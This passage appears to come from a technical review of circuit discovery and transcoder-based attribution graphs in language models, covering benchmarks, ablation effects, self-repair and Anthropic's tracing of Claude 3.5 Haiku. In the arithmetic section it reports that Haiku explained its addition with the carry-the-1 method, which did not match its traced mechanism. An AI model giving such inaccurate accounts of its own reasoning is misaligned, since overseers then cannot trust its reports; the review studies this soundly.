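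| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

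The indirect object task and arithmetic leave hardly any room for improvement. The gradient methods do less well on school science questions, and plain EAP does about as well as EAP-IG in most columns of the results table. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from several methods and achieved the best CPR on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG. But a circuit that outperforms the model by so much describes it poorly.

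Little had changed by mid-2026. Arora and colleagues found that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduced another method that scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes many of these methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

MIB also includes small models with known circuits, and the methods rank differently on them. On a scale where higher is better, the version of EAP-IG in the table scored 0.71, slightly below EAP at 0.73. A version of EAP-IG that averages over activations rather than embeddings scored 0.81, and random scoring got 0.44. This suggests that a method that is better at finding circuits that reproduce a model's answers is not necessarily better at finding the mechanism behind them.

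### Components that every task needs

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers on a task and still reveal little about that task, because it might consist of parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

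For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. "Reuse" is the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They then set the task's circuit to zero, measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples, and repeated this with the circuits of the other five tasks. The "specificity gap" is the loss from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit.

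| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, the same nodes recur across examples of a task, but they are hardly specific to it. Removing the circuit for science questions hurts performance on addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does.

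MLP layers account for much of this. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and the top 10% of its 234 nodes is about 23 nodes. If nearly all 23 are MLP layers, the circuits for any two tasks will share at least about 20 of them. So the circuits lack specificity partly because the nodes are so large. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing to copy.

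Li and Subramani also removed only the parts that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained the parts. Addition was an exception. When they removed the parts exclusive to its circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. This suggests that circuits of heads and layers can sometimes isolate parts that matter mainly for one task.

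Neurons show the opposite pattern. The few that recur matter a good deal to their own task and much less to others, but they make up only about 4% of the circuit on a typical example, so a list of them leaves out most of what the model does on any one prompt. On the indirect object task, removing the recurring neurons did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because attention heads do most of the computation there. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features as nodes and found similar results, with only slightly more reuse.

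The contents of a circuit depended more on the discovery method than on the task. The overlap between two circuits is the number of nodes they share divided by the number that appear in either, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23 when the nodes were heads and layers. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

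The methods also differed in how necessary their circuits were, even though both do well on MIB. Removing an EAP-IG circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of similar parts did, by an extra 56% of the original accuracy. For RelP, the extra drop was only 11%.

The circuits may overlap because the model reuses general-purpose parts, a possibility Li and Subramani consider. A part that finds relevant words in a prompt, for instance, would help with all six tasks. Such parts would be worth studying for their own sake, but finding them in two circuits would be weak evidence that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Researchers have often inferred a shared algorithm from this kind of overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating logical expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with worked examples.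 The smaller circuit had 1,041 edges, 653 of which were also in the other. They concluded that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both settings. That may well be right, since edges are a finer unit than layers, but they didn't compare these circuits with one for an unrelated task.

Li and Subramani's models were small by 2026 standards, and none of their tasks required several steps of reasoning. Larger models might have room for more specialised parts.

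### One task, several mechanisms

The discovery methods average their scores over all the prompts for a task, which makes sense only if the model handles those prompts in the same way. Otherwise, the resulting circuit can combine different mechanisms. For example, Rai and colleagues got a single circuit from a mixture of prompts for two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. Of that circuit's edges, 28% were in the circuits for both tasks, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither.

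A model might use different mechanisms even for prompts from a single task. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter while keeping the rule that determines the answer. For example, they varied whether a sentence mentioned two people or three, and whether a question was about the first box in a list or the eighth. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested each circuit on other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance would explain.

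| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that box but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

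These totals mostly reflect the boxes task, which supplies about three quarters of the pairs. On sequence completion, every pair transferred. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because the harder variant may use everything the easier one does and something more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers worked for sums of two, but a circuit for two did not work for three. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is the seven pairs, only 5% of the total, in which neither circuit worked for the other variant.

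Rai and colleagues' remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits. Their procedure is:

1. Compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, record which edges account for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run the usual discovery method on each group.

The grouping works well when the differences are large. In GPT-2 Small, it split a mixture of indirect object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. Splitting the same prompts at random produced circuits that worked on everything. For the seven pairs of variants that did not transfer at all, the groups largely matched the variants, although Rai and colleagues had told the algorithm how many groups to make. In four of the seven pairs, each group's circuit clearly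 worked on one variant but not the other. Random groups showed some separation of this kind in two of the seven.

For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. So the procedure can reveal a sharp division that a researcher had not thought of, but it cannot yet determine whether a subtler one exists. Any errors in the EAP-IG scores also affect the groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis about a mechanism, and a researcher still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common.

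### Dependence on the ablation

The faithfulness score depends on the choice of ablation, so when a discovery method uses the score to guide its search, that choice also affects which circuit the method finds.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were not in doubt. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced them with zeros.

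Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two circuits gets the better score. They made many circuits of equal size, without any search, by swapping some parts of published circuits for parts outside them. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on another set. A pair is "misranked" if the circuit with the better score agrees with the model less often.

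With replacement activations from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four language tasks. Most of these mistakes were minor, since the misranked circuits differed in agreement by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average. With zeros as replacements, the error rate on the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about the rate expected from random guessing, and the better-scoring circuit in misranked pairs was on average 25.5 points worse in agreement. Circuits found by actual discovery methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, were harder to rank. Even with activations from other prompts, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of those pairs, depending on the method.

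Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the replacement of signals from outside the circuit. The parts inside keep computing on the replacement signals, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate them. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs, which reversed the ranking in 96. Because they selected both the pairs and the signals, the test shows that changed signals can cause the mistake, but not how often they do.

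Their standard of comparison has a weakness too, because they also had to replace everything outside a circuit with activations from other prompts to find out which answer the circuit gives. The study therefore shows that two reasonable measures of a circuit often disagree, but it can't fully establish which of the two circuits is closer to the model's real mechanism.

Broad comparisons between many circuits seem to depend less on the type of ablation than the choice between two particular circuits does. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average activations in place of zeros. Accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and layers, and the specificity gap for EAP-IG was 1.6 points instead of 0.7.

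Ablating with zeros worked best in Conmy and colleagues' compiled models but badly on Geng and colleagues' greater-than task, so a general rule about which ablation to use seems unlikely. A more modest approach is to follow Miller and colleagues and treat the ablation as part of any claim about a circuit.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are the best-known example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for damage to earlier ones. Researchers also call it the Hydra effect, after the title of a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues. A copy-suppression head can have a similar effect without being a backup. If the heads that predict "Mary" stop working, the copy-suppression head has less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" falls by less than it otherwise would.

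Such compensation is a problem for any method that tests one part at a time. Suppose two parts, $a$ and $b$, can each produce the answer alone, so that $L = \min(a + b, 1)$. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If ACDC tests $a$ first, it finds that replacing $a$ changes nothing and drops it. Replacing $b$ then removes the answer, so ACDC keeps $b$. If it had started with $b$, it would have kept $a$. Either circuit scores perfectly, but neither shows that the model has a backup. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing affected ACDC's results.

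EAP gives both parts a score of zero here, because the metric is flat when $a + b = 2$. This score is correct for replacing either part alone, which would have no effect. EAP-IG also uses gradients from points where neither part is fully active, so it gives each part −0.6 and finds both in this simple case.

Bhaskar and colleagues looked for a related problem in four Edge Pruning circuits. They removed each edge once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compared the damage. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, almost in proportion. But removing some edges slightly damaged the circuit but not the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit may lack the model's backups, or that the full model may compensate for a lost edge in ways the circuit cannot. They recommend checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model.

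Wang and colleagues' completeness test can also expose missing backups, but it is hard to know which combinations of parts to remove from the circuit and the model. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and automatically discovered circuits often have hundreds of edges.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

If either of two parts of a model can play the same role in a behaviour, more than one circuit fits that behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when its value cannot be determined from the data, and circuits are non-identifiable in a similar sense when the usual tests do not narrow the candidates to one.

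Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks in GPT-2 Small, changing only the random starting point. The 12 circuits for a task were about equally sparse and faithful, but the overlap in edges between pairs of circuits was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.6 share three quarters of their edges, so about a quarter of each circuit could have been different without affecting the score.

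These circuits all came from one method, which may search in similar places each time. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues that found several circuits with little overlap for the same task. The low agreement between EAP-IG and RelP in Li and Subramani's study also suggests that different circuits can be found for one task, although they did not ensure that the two methods' circuits were equally faithful.

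Several different circuits can each be enough to produce a behaviour, so finding more than one doesn't conflict with a claim that a circuit is sufficient. The claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism is harder to defend when another run of the same program gives a different one. A partial remedy is to run the search several times and trust the edges that keep appearing. This would work if the remaining edges are interchangeable, as the backup heads roughly are, but it would miss a mechanism that the model uses but other edges can imitate. Li and Subramani raise the possibility of defining a circuit as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. That would describe the redundancy more accurately, but lose much of the simplicity that made circuits attractive.

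### From a list of edges to an explanation

Even a circuit that passed all these tests would be a list of connections whose functions somebody would have to explain. Edge Pruning's circuit for CodeLlama-13B on prompts with instructions contains less than 0.03% of the model's edges and gets 79% of the logical expressions right, compared with 82% for the full model. This is impressive compression, but the circuit still has 1,041 edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only small fragments of it.

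One fragment consists of two heads. In an expression such as "True and False", a head in layer 8 attends from "and" to the word before it. A head in layer 10 attends from "False" back to "and", where it can read what the earlier head wrote. Bhaskar and colleagues hypothesize that the pair may compute the value of the expression, but say this needs further experiments. The same attention pattern appears when the first half is a long bracketed expression, and they speculate that the model computes a tentative value for that half and checks it later.

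Nodes with recognisable meanings might make such lists easier to read. David Udell tried this in GPT-2 Small with a gradient method that uses sparse autoencoder features as nodes. He tested a very small sample of five everyday prompts, such as "Make America Great", and in two of them the most important feature favoured the word the model predicted. For those two, he traced the strongest connections back to earlier features, most of which had no clear meaning. Udell suspected that the trouble came from using autoencoders that approximate each layer separately. He thought cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used to trace how Claude adds two-digit numbers, were more promising.

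## How far has feature-level circuit tracing got in large language models?

Sparse autoencoder features are hard to use as nodes in a circuit because they describe what a model's activations contain, but not how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. An MLP sits between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next, and the earlier feature may affect many of the MLP's neurons, each with a nonlinear response. A transcoder avoids this problem by using sparsely active features to approximate the MLP, predicting its output from its input. Researchers can then trace one feature's effect on another without going through the original neurons.

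In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing circuits with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method can reveal intermediate steps that nobody thought to look for. However, it explains one prompt at a time, and it describes a substitute that may work differently from the model itself.

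### Building an attribution graph

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

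JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ closer to the MLP's real output while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers because models often amplify the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read.

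To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, a researcher then does the following:

1. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they take there.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.
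4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the resulting graph to its most important nodes and edges.
6. Label the features, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".
7. Change some of these features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

After step 3, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work alike.

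Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation makes step 4 simple, since the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route between the two features through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose that a "say Austin" feature receives 3.0 from Texas features, 1.5 from "say a capital" features and 0.5 from error terms. Its input is 5.0, and the Texas features account for 60% of it.

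Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the pruning program ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The $A^2$ term covers paths with two steps. If one node supplies half of a second node's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, the first has an influence of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ along that path. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers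 group them by hand.

Only step 7 tests the original model. Researchers usually suppress a supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. They then check which later features weaken and whether the answer changes. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, the way researchers make the change almost guarantees that suppressing A will weaken B, so the informative results are whether C also weakens and whether the output changes as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each test and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests easier to pass.

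### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first inferred that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph contains a two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" features. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one.

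Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

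The best evidence comes from swapping features between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues identified the California features in a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes required much stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

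### Rhymes, languages and sums

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku sometimes picks the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before writing that line, rather than improvising until the last word. After a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and activating a "green" feature changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, including "like".

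In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The transcoder may lack features for many words, or Haiku may not always plan.

The researchers also prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they assigned to multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language it was using, although the new features had to be about six times as active as normal. The graph could not show how "small" becomes "large", because that step seems to depend on where the model attends.

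To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several routes in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out the last digit, using "lookup table" features that respond to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

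The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the original sum, because the feature performs the same addition in a different setting.

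Arithmetic also let the researchers check their labels, because they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had concluded from samples of text that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. Labels are presumably less reliable for features such as "harmful request", because nobody can list all the inputs.

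### How often does it work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to quantify, and it measures their own satisfaction rather than the accuracy of the graphs. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

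Other groups have reproduced many of the findings. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, mostly on small open models. On a version of the Dallas prompt, Google's Gemma 2 2B also used Texas features to reach "Austin", alongside a shortcut. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark the end of a clause. Changing these features altered how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause.

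Goodfire returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2. Earlier researchers had identified the important MLPs but not how they compare two years. Some transcoder features follow narrow rules. One is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it lowers the scores of smaller numbers and raises those of larger ones. Others favour large numbers whatever the starting year. Another favours even numbers after an odd one, which doesn't help with this task. This account is more detailed than the earlier one, but the narrowness of the rules may come from the transcoder, whose training rewards features that are rarely active.

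The collaboration also found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than separate transcoders for each layer, though not dramatically better. In one experiment, extra training on the model's final output brought a set of transcoders closer to GPT-2's predictions, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. But this did not make the explanation more complete. The share of the graph's influence that came from input tokens, rather than error terms, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

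### Errors, missing features and single prompts

The error terms are often large. The best transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the best one for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. When the latter replaced the MLPs without any error terms, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases.)

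In a graph, an error term is a node with no inputs and no interpretation, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find out why Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are often those safety researchers most want to understand.

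Intervention tests suggest that short steps in a graph are more reliable than long chains. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The researchers also disturbed the original model and its substitute in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

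Some mechanisms depend on inactive features, which do not appear in the graph by default. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. Explaining why the model confidently answers a question requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this only works with some idea of what to compare.

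Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to split concepts more finely, so increasing a transcoder's size can reduce its errors but make it harder to see what different prompts have in common.

This makes it harder to get from a graph of one prompt to a general mechanism. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat like the circles in the small modular addition networks. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup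 tables instead. The two descriptions may be compatible, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" these geometric structures into many separate features. Anthropic's researchers also tried to read the connections between features across all prompts, but interference made most of the connections hard to understand.

### Explaining where the model attends

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out the main step of some computations. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word. Researchers had explained this kind of attention in a two-layer transformer in 2021 by reading the weights of its induction heads.

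Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. If sparse autoencoders describe the residual stream as a sum of features, both at the position doing the attending (the query) and at the position it might attend to (the key), a head's QK score also becomes a sum:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

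Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and the key, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, a score has 10,000 terms, so researchers look at the largest.

Researchers also have to know which attention head carried the information along an edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. With this method, however, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the graph is more specific to the prompt.

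On the Aunt Sally prompt, the extended method recovered both halves of the induction mechanism. Some heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they also fixed the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to remove the features from fewer than half as many, so other heads had probably been compensating, as in the self-repair seen in GPT-2 Small.

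On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model's attention heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. They could not work out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid that part of the computation.

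The researchers also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one at the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish right from wrong in "18+5=23?", so they may be a fairly general check of whether two things go together. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

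The method explains attention scores, but attention also depends on competition between positions. A head may attend to one word mainly because the scores for the others are low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. They also have to find out what the same head does on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for that kind of investigation.

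Another approach is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. In an early step, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) joined transcoders to the part of attention that copies information, producing a graph that is exactly linear on a given input. The OpenMOSS research group has since built replacement models that include attention. Kamath and colleagues tried a multi-token transcoder, whose features each use their own combination of the model's attention heads. It avoids the problem of exponentially many routes, but they chose sparse autoencoders instead because the transcoder's errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

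### The right output through the wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could be misleading. In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder memorised a repeated input because training penalised active units. Computing the absolute values of the input's three nonzero entries takes three active units, while the memorised answer takes one. Memorisation depended on the product of the input's frequency and the strength of that penalty. Repeating the input in 5% of the data was enough to produce a false unit that memorised it.

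Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. The memorising unit makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs, so it shows up in the Jacobian even when the outputs are right. Adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians removed the false unit but left some of the others slightly distorted. The remedy may not carry over to language models, because Olah expects superposition to blur their Jacobians, in which case a perfect match might not be desirable.

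An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output using only what is available at that layer, which limits how far its mechanism can stray. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because an early feature can write the result of a later step directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from February 2026, shows what can go wrong, using a tiny network with hand-set weights. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes

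$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered these two steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. Four of its first-layer features recognised the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer straight into the second layer's output. Someone reading its graph would conclude that the network looks up the answer in one step.

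The usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes, and by Pythagoras' theorem, $N$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a combined length of only $\sqrt{N}$. Writing to four layers therefore incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. An early feature that already has to be active can add later steps with little extra penalty.

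The evidence from real models is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Separate transcoders spread the contributions fairly evenly across layers, although a different group had trained those transcoders.

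The two kinds of graph can also support different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised a common software licence and predicts "sell" at the end of one of its lists of verbs. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the other graph suggested that the model combines memorised text with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This favours the second explanation but doesn't settle which graph is right, because the true mechanism is unknown. Shortcuts are also easy in the toy network because it has only 16 possible inputs, whereas a lookup table for ordinary language would need far more entries.

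Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible example of this in their Copenhagen prompt. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer graph did not. Crosscoders, a related tool, are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers at once to find features that those layers share. But *fmxcoders*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that only one or two layers effectively drive the average crosscoder feature.

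### Tracing circuits in ordinary neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids both reconstruction errors and the risk that a learned substitute invents a mechanism. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They achieved this by measuring neuron values before the MLP's output matrix mixes them and scoring the neurons with RelP. Researchers had mostly ruled out neuron circuits because they expected them to be too large and too hard to interpret.

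They then traced the Dallas question in the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that closely matched the ones in Haiku, including Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

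Changing the activity of one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. So at least some steps that researchers had traced with transcoders are also visible in individual neurons.

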